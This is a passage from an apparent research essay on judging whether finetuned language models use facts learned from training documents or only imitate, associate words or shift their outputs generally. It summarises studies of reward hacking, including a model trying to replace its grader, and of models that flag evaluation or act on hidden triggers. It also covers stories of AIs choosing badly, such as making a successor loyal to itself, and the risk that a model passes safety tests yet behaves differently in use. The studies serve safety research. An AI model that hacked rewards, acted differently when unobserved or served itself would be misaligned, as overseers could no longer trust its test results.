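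It is tempting to conclude that the model simply imitated the worked examples, but the scores before the third step don't quite fit. At that point both Charter models, with and without worked examples, chose the Charter's crew 38% of the time. If the model had been copying the examples directly, the difference should probably have been visible already. It appeared only after the model had seen the sample assignments, so the worked examples may have mattered mainly by affecting how the model interpreted those samples. (Before the third step the models were also bad at the task, and about 40% of the time they picked a crew that neither policy favoured, so this is not a very sensitive comparison.)

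The remaining 15 points probably include a real effect of description alone, but its size is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers removed worked examples by filtering on the instruction given to the model that wrote each document, and that model did not always follow the instruction. The general document they print as a sample contains a small worked example, in which a crew called Nettlewave has three deferrals, another called Pinewake has one, and the higher number wins. Second, they trained only one model per condition, and control models that differed only in the amount of unrelated text in their training data scored from 18% to 29% on the same test.

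### Demonstrating only what the test leaves out

Berglund and colleagues demonstrated three jobs and tested seven others. This design is sensible as long as a model can't score on the tested jobs by copying the demonstrated behaviour.

Such copying probably occurred. One of the demonstrated jobs was to reply in French. The team used ChatGPT to grade Albatross, the chatbot that answers incorrectly, and their grading instructions include a rule for replies in French, with an example. They would have had little need for that rule unless some model had answered in French while playing Albatross. The French replies lowered the score here, but would have raised it if the test had accepted any foreign language.

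A later experiment in the same paper suggests how much stronger demonstrations can be than descriptions. LLaMA-7B was trained on descriptions saying that Barracuda speaks French and that Narwhal (with a new job) speaks Spanish, along with demonstrations for Barracuda only. It then replied in French as Barracuda 6.1% of the time and in Spanish as Narwhal 0.01% of the time. Both rates are low, but if a few demonstrations of Spanish had slipped into the training data, the experimenters could have mistaken the result for a large effect of the descriptions.

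Baines and colleagues applied the same defence to individual rules. The Charter documents covered all seven rules for choosing a crew, but the sample assignments depended on only five. These samples now openly favoured the Charter over the cheapest crew, and every model learned the five rules, including the control models, which were not trained on any documents about the Charter. On the other two rules, the Charter documents raised accuracy from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Imitating the sample assignments can't explain these gains, because the control models were trained on the same samples.

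The documents still contained worked examples of the two rules. When the researchers replaced these with general discussion, the gains shrank in both models. They report reductions "by a factor of" 0.73 and 0.35, which could mean the share of the gain that remained or the share that was lost. Either way, keeping demonstrations out of the last stage of training isn't enough to rule out copying if an earlier stage includes them.

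Leaving a behaviour out of the demonstrations can also make a test unfairly hard. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and finetuned models on sample programs that used only four of them. As finetuning went on, the models became less likely to follow the other four, which surprised the researchers. This is roughly what we would expect from imitation, because a model that sees hundreds of correct programs without a certain feature may learn to leave it out, even if it remembers the rule.

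Researchers can control for imitation by giving two models the same demonstrations and varying only their earlier training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a test in which only the treatment model was first trained on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. The researchers then finetuned it and a control model in seven rounds on behaviour increasingly typical of one chatbot, Axolotl. With GPT-4o, the treatment model's tendency to behave like Axolotl rose sharply from the fourth round, and the effect was weaker in the control. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, there was no significant difference. The treatment and control models could both imitate the demonstrations, so imitation alone doesn't explain the gap in GPT-4o.

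### Demonstrations that point the other way

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) combined demonstrations with descriptions that sometimes contradicted the demonstrated pattern. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant always refuses to give medical advice about a body part ("How can I deal with an ear that's infected?") and always helps with a broken object, such as a chair. Four other body parts and four other objects appeared only in descriptions. Half of these descriptions fit the pattern and half contradicted it, for example by stating that the assistant should answer questions about a certain body part.

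The refusals all began with "Sorry" and the helpful answers with "Sure", so the researchers could compare the probabilities of these two words. For each item left out of the conversations, they calculated

*E* = *s* × [log(*p*₁(Sure) / *p*₁(Sorry)) − log(*p*₀(Sure) / *p*₀(Sorry))]

Here *p*₁ is a probability in the model trained on conversations and descriptions, and *p*₀ is the same probability in a model trained on the conversations alone. The sign *s* is +1 if the description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for a refusal. *E* is therefore positive whenever the description moves the model toward the behavior the description calls for. Both models were trained on the same conversations, so if the models only imitate those conversations, *E* should be about zero.

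Over 20 repetitions, the average was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The descriptions did something that the demonstrations can't explain. They didn't do much, however. Meinke and Evans put the change at roughly a move from 1% to 3% in the probability of "Sure", and starting from exactly 1%, the formula gives only 1.8%. The model would still refuse nearly every time. This design gives good evidence that an effect exists, at the cost of making it very small. (It doesn't exclude every simpler explanation, since particular words in the descriptions might push the model towards "Sure".)

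Baines and colleagues found a similar imbalance with a newer and much larger model. After training on documents about the Charter and then finetuning on only ambiguous assignments, GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time. When they repeated the finetuning with 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, that share fell to 13%. In the opposite case, a model trained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

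The 164 samples had a big advantage over the documents because they came last and looked just like the test. A similar number of demonstrations scattered through a corpus of articles might have much less effect. But the result matters for experimenters who generate finetuning samples automatically, since an error in one sample out of fifty could decide the outcome.

### Stories about AIs behaving well or badly

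Some experiments deliberately use documents that show the behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether stories about AIs make a model behave like the AIs in them. They pretrained several versions of a small model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, changing only the material about AI. Doing this with a large model would be too expensive.

Their test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one, an AI chooses whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the AI itself. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources about AI safety. For each of those, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents include research papers, news reports and film plots, and they explain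 why the AI avoided the other option. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

One model's training data included the good stories and another's included the bad ones, at about 1% of the data in each case. A third model's data included neither, and a fourth's had most discussion of AI filtered out. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any further training.

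| Training data | Scenarios with matching stories | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus bad stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus good stories | 9% | 6% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The bad stories raised the score by 6 points where the model had read thousands of versions of the same situation, and not at all where it hadn't. This is exactly the effect expected if the model was copying its training documents. Even the 6-point increase may not be a sign of worse intentions, because a model that picked between the two options at random would score 50%.

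After training on the good stories, the model chose the bad option far less often even in scenarios with no matching story, so it can't have been recalling what an AI did in that particular situation. It could still have been imitating the AIs in the stories more broadly, having learned that they take the honest and cooperative option. Withholding the textbook scenarios doesn't rule this out. Tice and colleagues would probably accept that, since they claim that models pick up expectations about how AIs behave and then fulfil them.

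Simple imitation does not easily explain the results of later training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model whose pretraining included the bad stories chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When pretraining included the bad stories only near the end, the harm lasted.

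OpenAI tried the same stories on a stronger model. The experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, started from a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy read 230,000 of the good stories, another read 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third read neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training. The researchers tested them on three sets of tasks, each less like the stories than the one before:

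- **Multiple-choice scenarios from Tice and colleagues.** The copies came out in the expected order, with the good stories ahead of no stories and the bad stories last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook scenarios.
- **Conversations.** On five of the seven tests, the copies that had read good and bad stories did about equally well. The good stories helped more in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, and the bad stories helped more in a test of concern for people's long-term interests.
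- **Tasks where the model takes actions**, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

The effect is strongest in the situations the stories describe and then fades, as one would expect if the model had learned to reproduce those situations. This isn't proof, because any weak effect might fade in the same way, and the training on reasoning could have weakened it. OpenAI quotes scores for the original study (about 60% and 75% good choices) that don't match the February 2026 version of that paper, so it is hard to say how much the effect shrank.

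In the conversation tests, both copies that had read stories did at least as well as the copy that had read none, even when the AIs in the stories behaved badly. Imitation does not explain this result. OpenAI suggests that the documents made the subject of AI alignment more salient to the model. If so, the subject of the stories mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Comparing only stories about well-behaved AIs with no stories would have made the improvement look like imitation of good behaviour.

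### Documents about the model itself, and about reward

Documents can also describe a model's conduct without telling a story about it. Hu and colleagues built one of their corpora around a short list of claims, some of them about Claude, such as that it "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". After training on this corpus, their most capable model reward hacked in 9.1% of responses, up from 4.7%. The rate for a version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rose from 4.1% to 7.2%.

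Copied wording is unlikely to explain the results, because the tasks asked for things like product reviews and lists of political donors, while the documents discussed reward hacking only in general terms. In a coding test, the model tried to replace the function that graded its work in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on the documents. The prompt for this test included the grading code with comments pointing out the flaw, so the model could have used the trick without learning it in training.

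A much better explanation is that the model is playing the part the documents describe. A model that takes itself to be Claude, and has read thousands of times that Claude exploits its graders, can exploit them too without caring about reward. But the same corpus also contains claims about the world that a model seeking reward could act on, including that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit and that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. Hu and colleagues taught both kinds of claim together, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Training one model on only the claims about Claude and another on only the claims about the environments would be a way to tell them apart.

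The documents about X100, fictional models that print a section sign when they believe they are being evaluated, raise the same issue in a simpler form. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that behaves as the documents describe, so imitating the fictional models counts as success. The sign is evidence that the model treats a prompt as a test, but it shouldn't be read as evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

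Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving compliant AIs out of their documents about the grader. However, ordinary pretraining text contains plenty of AIs that chase reward, and a model that learns what its grader likes could still imitate them. Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose the bad option 14 to 18 points less often than the model trained on ordinary data, which suggests that this pretraining text matters.

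## Word associations and general changes from finetuning

Even if a model replies in German as Pangolin, without copying and with no cue except the name, it may not be applying the fact. It may have learned only to associate the word "Pangolin" with the word "German". Or finetuning may have made all of its replies more likely to be in German.

The usual test, asking Pangolin a question, can't distinguish between these explanations, but other tests can. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

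| What the experimenter does | The model applies the fact | The model has only the word association | Finetuning shifted every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Pangolin about the weather | German | German | German |
| Asks Albatross about the weather | English | English | German |
| Asks about the weather, naming no chatbot | English | English | German |
| Asks what pangolins eat | English | German | German |
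| Trains another copy on "Pangolin never answers in German", then asks Pangolin about the weather | English | German | German |

### Facts with no reason to go together

The chatbot experiment gave the model ample opportunity to learn a word association. Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the descriptions and discarded any rewording that lacked certain phrases, such as "German". The varied rewordings that raised accuracy to 17% therefore all contained those phrases.

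Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models readily link two facts whether or not there is a reason to link them. They invented 100 people and finetuned five models on sentences about where each person lives. For 20 people, the training data also gave the language they speak, which always matched the city (French for Paris, Japanese for Tokyo). They then tested the models on the languages of the other 80. For example, a model trained on Raul's city, Paris, but not on his language should answer "French".

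They repeated the experiment with arbitrary pairings. In one, people born in Brazil code in Assembly. In another, each city is paired with the wrong language, so Parisians speak Mandarin. The score is the average number of wrong candidates, out of nine, that the model ranks as more likely than the right one, so zero is perfect. A model that ranked the five languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would score about 2.

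| Pairing | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country of birth and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

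Seventeen of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairings are better than 2, although the models were trained on only four complete examples of each pair. The real languages were easiest for every model, probably because it had already learned them in pretraining. Scores just below 2 are weak evidence, since the researchers tried six learning rates (a setting for how strongly each example changes the model) and reported the one with the best test score. But Gemma's 0.19 for people who speak the wrong language for their city is hard to attribute to chance. The models also learned some of the link when the researchers randomly paired birthplaces with sports for 500 real people.

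Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary answers hallucinations, which seems a little harsh. If everyone from Brazil whose programming language you know uses Assembly, it is reasonable to guess that the next Brazilian does too. But the result means that "Raul speaks French" is poor evidence that the model used its knowledge of what people in Paris speak, because it might have answered "Mandarin" just as readily if the training examples had paired Paris with Mandarin.

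Their mathematical analysis of a much smaller network, with a single layer, suggests why so few examples are enough. Let *h* be the score the network gives the right answer minus the score it gives some wrong one. Training pushes *h* to at least 1 (in suitable units) for everything in the training data. For people whose second fact is missing from the training data, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

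*h* ≥ min(√(*m*₁ / *m*₂), 1)

where *m*₁ is the number of people in each group with both facts in the training data and *m*₂ is the number with only the first. With 4 and 16 people, as in the experiment above, *h* is at least √(4/16) = 0.5, so the right answer comes out ahead. It would still come out ahead if *m*₁ were 1. The reason is that training favours solutions built from few distinct patterns. It is cheaper to store "belongs to the Paris group" once and use it for both questions than to store each person's city and language separately, so a new member of the group inherits the second fact. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the two facts have a causal connection.

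This mechanism could produce a false success in a chatbot experiment if the training data described two chatbots as German-speaking and included example replies from one of them. The model could then reply in German as the second chatbot too, just as it carried Assembly over to the next Brazilian. Berglund and colleagues avoided this by never demonstrating any job they tested.

They did not control for the simpler link between a name and a word. One control is to add a causally unrelated pair to the corpus. For example, the documents could mention that Pangolin's developers printed its manual in Spanish, often enough that "Spanish" appears near "Pangolin" as often as "German" does. This would give the model no reason to reply in Spanish. If it replied in Spanish about as often as in German, the association would explain the German replies. If it replied only in German, it must have learned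 something about how "German" and "Pangolin" are related. The unrelated word has to be the same kind of word as the expected answer, because a word like "teal" could be strongly associated with Pangolin and still never appear in a reply about the weather.

### Documents that deny the fact

In a stricter control, the experimenter finetunes another copy of the model on documents stating that Pangolin never answers in German. These documents match the original ones in number and variety of phrasing. If this copy replies in English and the original copy replies in German, the difference depends on what the documents claim, not only on the words "Pangolin" and "German" appearing in them.

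If both copies reply in German, the result is harder to interpret. The second copy may have learned only the association, or it may have lost the word "never" in training and learned the false claim that Pangolin answers in German. In the latter case, it could be applying a claim it learned, though not the one in its documents. Asking the model directly whether Pangolin uses German helps to separate the two cases. If it says no but still uses German as Pangolin, it is not acting on the fact it can state. If it answers incorrectly, it never learned the denial, so its German replies don't count against the original experiment.

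A bare denial also doesn't specify what Pangolin does instead. It is probably better to write documents in which Pangolin answers in English and passes requests for German to another chatbot, Heron. These documents still contain both "Pangolin" and "German", and they give the model a definite alternative to learn.

Berglund and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, using conflicting claims instead of denials. Their training data described 60 chatbots and attributed each description to one of two fictitious news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which matched the claims of one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

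The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 92% when three in four agreed, and 60% when they were evenly split. Each chatbot's name had appeared alongside two rival jobs, so an association between name and job explains little of this preference. The model must also have learned which outlet tended to be right. However, it only had to recall a description. Early runs in which it had to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

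### What finetuning adds to the activations

A general change is harder to spot than an association because it doesn't depend on any word in the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for one inside the model. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks from earlier work on out-of-context reasoning:

- **Risk.** The model repeatedly chooses the risky option, or repeatedly the safe one, without any label for which is which. The test is whether it then describes itself as risky or safe.
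- **Places.** The model learns distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The test is whether it can name the city and answer questions about it.
- **Functions.** The model learns what a function with a meaningless name returns for various inputs. The test is whether it can describe the function, for example as 3*x* + 2.

All of these teach by example rather than by description, so the results may not carry over fully to experiments like the one with Pangolin.

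The researchers finetuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which they placed in a single layer. At each *token* (a word or piece of a word), the layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, and the add-on changes them by adding a vector *d*. If finetuning had taught the model to treat different texts differently, *d* should point in different directions for different texts.

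They measured *d* at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Then they compared the 40 directions pair by pair, and nearly all of them lay along the same line. In symbols,

*d*(*x*) ≈ *c*(*x*) · *v*

where *v* is a fixed direction and *c*(*x*) is a number that depends on the text *x*. Researchers call a fixed list of numbers that they add to the activations a *steering vector*. The add-on was pushing the model along *v* even while it read about Nelson. But the comparison ignored sign, so *c*(*x*) could differ in size from text to text, or even switch from positive to negative. It shows that the direction is constant, not that the push is.

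To test whether the variation in *c*(*x*) matters, Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average. In the function task, adding the resulting fixed vector reproduced the effect of finetuning in early layers, but less reliably and with worse results on the out-of-context test. They then trained a steering vector from scratch, without the add-on. It did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, place and function tasks.

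Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of caution, or of Tokyo, and other parts of the model already use it, so finetuning only has to find a vector that activates it. Some of the vectors fit this explanation. The ten words closest to the vector from a model trained to play safe included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vectors for places and functions weren't readable in this way, and training again from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector.

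The "constant" description has two limits. In the place and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so the model didn't have to learn when to apply it. Also, when they let LoRA change every layer, as is more usual, the model failed the out-of-context tests for both tasks almost completely. The simple explanation for these tasks therefore comes from a simplified form of finetuning.

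A fixed vector can also raise scores in ways that have little to do with knowledge. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning and recovered much of the gain from full finetuning. The last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" and "Step".

### Conditional behaviour from a constant push

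A constant push can make a model behave one way in some cases and another way in others, if the model already treats those cases differently.

Suppose a model replies in German when its score is positive and in English otherwise. Before finetuning, it scores −1 on questions about Berlin and −6 on questions about Lagos. Finetuning adds 2 to every score, so the model now replies in German about Berlin (+1) and still replies in English about Lagos (−4). If the finetuning had taught it that Pangolin uses German for questions about Germany, the model would appear to follow that rule, even though both scores rose by the same amount.

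Wang and colleagues found a real case of this. They trained a model to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a certain trigger and the safe option otherwise. A single steering vector, added at the last token of every prompt, did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They suggest that it works through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The last token has a *query*, each token has a *key*, and the model draws more from tokens whose keys match the query. Adding a vector *v* at the last token changes its query, and the match with token *j* goes up by

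(*Wv*) · *k*ⱼ

where *W* is the matrix that produces queries and *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*. If the trigger's key happens to point in the direction of *Wv*, this term is large when the trigger is in the prompt and missing when it isn't. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when the researchers put the original queries back in every layer, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

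The out-of-context test for this task was whether the model could report that it had a trigger. The trained model did worse at this than the original, so the result isn't an example of out-of-context use. Ordinary LoRA failed too, so the failure wasn't specific to the steering vector. But the result shows that conditional behaviour alone doesn't rule out a constant push. The experimenter therefore has to choose cases that the original model should treat alike. Fictitious chatbots with arbitrarily assigned jobs work well, because nothing in pretraining should make a model more likely to use German as Pangolin than as Albatross.

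### Traces on unrelated text

The same kind of shift appears in models finetuned on synthetic documents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 finetuned models with their originals. Twenty of the finetuned models had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Between 20% and 80% of the words this average difference promoted most strongly were relevant to the finetuning topic. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model responded with something about a cake-baking method.

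They also gave the differences to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad topic or type of training for 91% of the models after at most five test prompts. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. So finetuning can leave a strong trace in a model that ordinary conversation doesn't reveal. If a few unrelated questions get normal answers, the shift is too small to change those answers, but it could still change one where the model was already close to answering differently, as with the questions about Berlin. Recording how likely the model was to reply in German is therefore better than recording only whether it did.

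Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. Every finetuning document is about the same topic, so a model can predict them all a little better by always favoring that topic. They tested this by resetting the activations along the shift to their original values. The finetuned models then got worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

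If that is right, mixing in ordinary text should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 synthetic ones made them much weaker. With equal numbers, GPT-5 could no longer identify the topic reliably. With twice as much ordinary text as synthetic, amplifying the difference had little more effect than in a model without the bias, although some topic words remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B. In one small Llama model, the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents half and half, which should have removed most of this bias. Minder and colleagues caution that narrow finetuning may have other side effects that their method doesn't detect.

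Finetuning can cause general changes that are unrelated to the topic of the documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false statements inside a special tag in the system prompt, and reports how strongly a model's internal activity marks a statement as false. Training lowered this measure from 1.46 to about 0 for statements inside the tag. For the same statements outside the tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, a drop of about four-fifths. Testing only inside the tag would have made the whole drop look like an effect of the tag, even though most of it also occurred without one.

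### Asking the wrong chatbot

An obvious way to check whether the German replies are specific to Pangolin is to ask another chatbot the same questions. Berglund and colleagues did this after a later stage of training, in which they rewarded LLaMA-7B for replying in German and it learned to do so most of the time. The prompts in that stage named only Pangolin. The researchers then tested the model as the French-speaking Barracuda and the Spanish-speaking Narwhal.

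Barracuda and Narwhal both used more German than before, but the increase was about ten times smaller for Barracuda than for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. According to the paper's main text, the model tends to reply in German under other chatbots' names too, but the measurements in the appendix support only a small spillover. They are also fairly good evidence that the name mattered. The reward never penalised German from other chatbots, so the model could have switched to German under every name with little loss of reward, but it mostly didn't do so.

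The spillover also included a rise in Narwhal's use of Spanish, from 0.01% to 0.15%, although nobody had rewarded Spanish. Berglund and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also became slightly more likely to use whichever language a chatbot's description calls for. A general drift away from English might explain it too, but Barracuda's use of French hardly changed. The effect is tiny, but it means that a wrong-entity check should record what else the other chatbots do, not just count their German replies.

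The main chatbot experiment would have benefited from the same check, because the inputs often indicated the task. Raccoon always received an adjective, and Aardvark always received a country. A model that had learned to answer adjectives with antonyms and countries with calling codes in general could have scored well on both without using the names. Giving Aardvark an adjective would have tested for this. The team later repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks, leaving out any whose inputs contained information about the task, and accuracy again rose with model size.

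Pangolin and Quokka received the same questions, so the name was the model's only clue to which task to do. LLaMA-7B usually recited Quokka's phrase when prompted as Quokka, and answered in German 9% of the time when prompted as Pangolin. The comparison is incomplete because the paper doesn't report how often each chatbot did the other's task.

An answer that changes with the input is not enough either. A model that learns the function 3*x* + 2 must give a different answer for every *x*, yet Wang and colleagues got this from a single vector at the function's name, because the model could already do the arithmetic. The rule itself has to change from case to case. Suppose the training documents contain these four facts (another invented example):

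| | Questions about money | Questions about travel |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | German | English |
| Heron | English | German |

Each name goes with German half the time, and so does each topic. With *p* for the share of German replies, the experimenter calculates

*I* = [*p*(Pangolin, money) − *p*(Pangolin, travel)] − [*p*(Heron, money) − *p*(Heron, travel)]

A model that follows the documents perfectly scores (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. A general shift towards German adds the same amount to all four shares and cancels out. An association between Pangolin and German adds equally to both of Pangolin's shares and cancels inside the first bracket, and an association between money and German cancels between the brackets. As with the tags K and R, this assumes that the effects are additive. A model could still pass by associating German with the combination of Pangolin and money, which is hard to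 distinguish from knowing the fact.

The drawback of this test is its difficulty. Models that struggle to learn "Pangolin answers in German" will do worse with four facts they must keep apart, so a low score would be weak evidence that a model can't use simpler facts.

### Whether a constant shift counts as use

There is a good case that a model has used the fact even if it passes because finetuning pushed all its outputs in one direction. The model would not have changed in this way without the training data, and the prompt did not contain the information. Evans allows the reasoning behind an answer to happen during training, so a model would qualify if it worked out "I take risks" while training and stored the result as a fixed vector. The vector that Wang and colleagues found also changed how the model described itself, which goes beyond repeating the trained choices.

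The argument against counting a constant shift as use of the fact is that the shift ignores the fact's conditions. "Pangolin answers in German" is a claim about one chatbot. A model that answers in German whatever its name is will answer correctly as Pangolin and incorrectly as Albatross for the same reason, so it would be odd to say it used a fact about Pangolin.

I think whether a constant shift in behaviour counts as using a fact depends on the fact. If the documents state that the model itself is cautious, becoming more cautious everywhere is a valid way to apply that fact, since it covers everything the model does. If a fact applies only in certain cases, the model should get credit only for the part of its behaviour that varies with whether the fact applies.

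Whether finetuning changes a model's behavior everywhere or only in some contexts matters because a model could pass a safety test and then behave differently in use. Suppose a model learns that graders reward polite refusals. If this causes a constant shift, the model refuses politely both during the test and afterwards, so the test result is accurate. The test would be misleading if the model refused only when a prompt appeared to be graded and complied otherwise, and a test that contains only such prompts can't detect that difference.

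## Baselines and the size of the effect

A model that replies in German as Pangolin has used the fact only if it would otherwise have replied in German less often. The size of the effect is the difference between the two probabilities:

Δ = *p*₁(*y* | *x*) − *p*₀(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the test prompt and *y* is the target output, such as a reply in German. *p*₁ is the probability of that output after training with the fact, and *p*₀ is its probability after matched training without it. "Matched" means that both copies start from the same model and get the same settings and the same amount and kind of text, so that only the fact differs. Experimenters average both probabilities over many prompts and several finetuning runs. (Near 0% and 100%, log-odds are a better scale than plain differences.)

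Most experiments lack a perfectly matched *control model*, a copy whose training lacks or changes the fact, so they use some other baseline. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In the invented example below, the model must pick Pangolin's reply from four versions in English, French, Spanish and German. The copy trained on "Pangolin answers in German" picks the German version 70% of the time.

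| Baseline | Picks German | Apparent effect | What else could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 45 points | The model's existing preferences, or any effect of finetuning |
| The untrained model | 12% | 58 points | Any effect of finetuning |
| A copy trained on unrelated text | 14% | 56 points | Reading about chatbots and languages |
| A copy trained on the same documents minus those about Pangolin | 28% | 42 points | The name "Pangolin", the word "German", or the extra text |
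| A copy trained on another fact about Pangolin, such as its release date | 30% | 40 points | The word "German" |
| Copies trained on "Pangolin answers in French" or "in Spanish" | 10% | 60 points | A word association between "Pangolin" and "German" |

The copy without the Pangolin documents picks German more often than the untrained model because it was still trained on documents about other chatbots that reply in foreign languages. The copies in the last row pick German least often because they have learned a competing answer. Part of that 60-point gap comes from the controls moving away from German, so the gap overstates how far the fact moved the first copy towards German.

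### When a model already has a favourite answer

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) faced several of these problems in *Connecting the Dots*, where they taught models facts that no training text states. In one task, they finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", which was about 11,800 km from Santiago. They left the name of this hidden city, Paris, out of the finetuning data. They then asked the model which city or country it was and what people eat there. Ten finetuned models, each tested on five hidden cities, named the right city 56% of the time on average.

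A random guess would be right 20% of the time on the researchers' five-option questions, but untrained models tend to pick the country in the middle when the options are a country and its nearest neighbours. A question about Paris that offered France and the countries around it would therefore have been easy for a model that had learned nothing. The researchers instead offered the countries closest to Belgium, including France.

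A model's preference for certain answers can also hide what it has learned. When the hidden city was Ankara, finetuned models tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Someone who counted only correct answers might conclude that the models had learned nothing from the distances, although they had identified the right country. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, famous cities in the main experiment.

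Testing the untrained model measures these preferences only if the model answers. When asked an open question about City 50337, it usually refused because it had never seen the name. The refusals made its score artificially low, so any finetuning that stopped them could have looked like an effect. In the city task, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used this baseline only for multiple-choice questions.

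A model's score before finetuning can be a poor baseline for comparing it with another model. In one task, a question asked how many functions the model had been choosing between, with five possible answers. Before finetuning, GPT-3.5 answered correctly about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, but GPT-4 did so much less often. If both models had reached 40% after finetuning, GPT-4 would have shown the larger gain only because it started lower.

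A copy of the model finetuned on unrelated text is a better baseline than one with no finetuning, because finetuning itself may stop refusals or change the style of the answers. The amount of unrelated text can also matter, as the spread among the control models in the Charter experiment showed.

### Asking the same model about other names

For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues measured the baseline on the finetuned model itself, not on a second model. In their function task, they finetuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 functions with random names. To find the baseline for the function *x* + 14, they asked the model to define functions with other names and counted how often it answered "*x* + 14". This is the wrong-chatbot check from the previous section, used as a baseline.

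It removes any general tendency to give the target answer, whether the tendency was there from the start or came from finetuning. But it isn't an estimate of *p*₀, because the model has still learned the fact, and has learned the other functions as well. Suppose it always answers with one of the 19 definitions and is right with probability *a*. The remaining probability, 1 − *a*, goes to the 18 wrong definitions, so a wrong name produces any particular definition with average probability

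*b* = (1 − *a*) / 18

If a model chooses at random among the 19 options, *a* and *b* are both 1/19, or about 5%. At *a* = 0.5, *b* is below 3%, and at *a* = 1 it is zero. Because the baseline *b* falls as *a* rises, the gap *a* − *b* grows slightly faster than *a*. This effect is small with 19 options, but with two options *b* is 1 − *a*, so the gap is twice the amount by which *a* exceeds 1/2.

The baseline also can't remove the effect of the name itself. Some random names began with "py", and the model occasionally answered as if Python were printing a function's address in memory. Treutlein and colleagues drew new names for each of their ten finetuning runs, which keeps the result from depending on one odd name.

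### Training models on other values

One of their tasks shows why it can be useful to finetune models on different values of the same fact. The models predicted single flips of four coins, two fair and two biased by the same amount in opposite directions. In half of the runs, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and in the other half, 80%. The researchers then asked the models whether 70 or 80 heads (or tails, for some questions) was more likely in 100 flips.

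All the models preferred 80, including those not trained on 80%, so a model trained on 80% could have looked right only because it favored the larger number. But the models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly than the others did. From the strength of the preference alone, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

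If *q*₈₀ and *q*₇₀ are the probabilities that the two kinds of model answer "80", their average accuracy is

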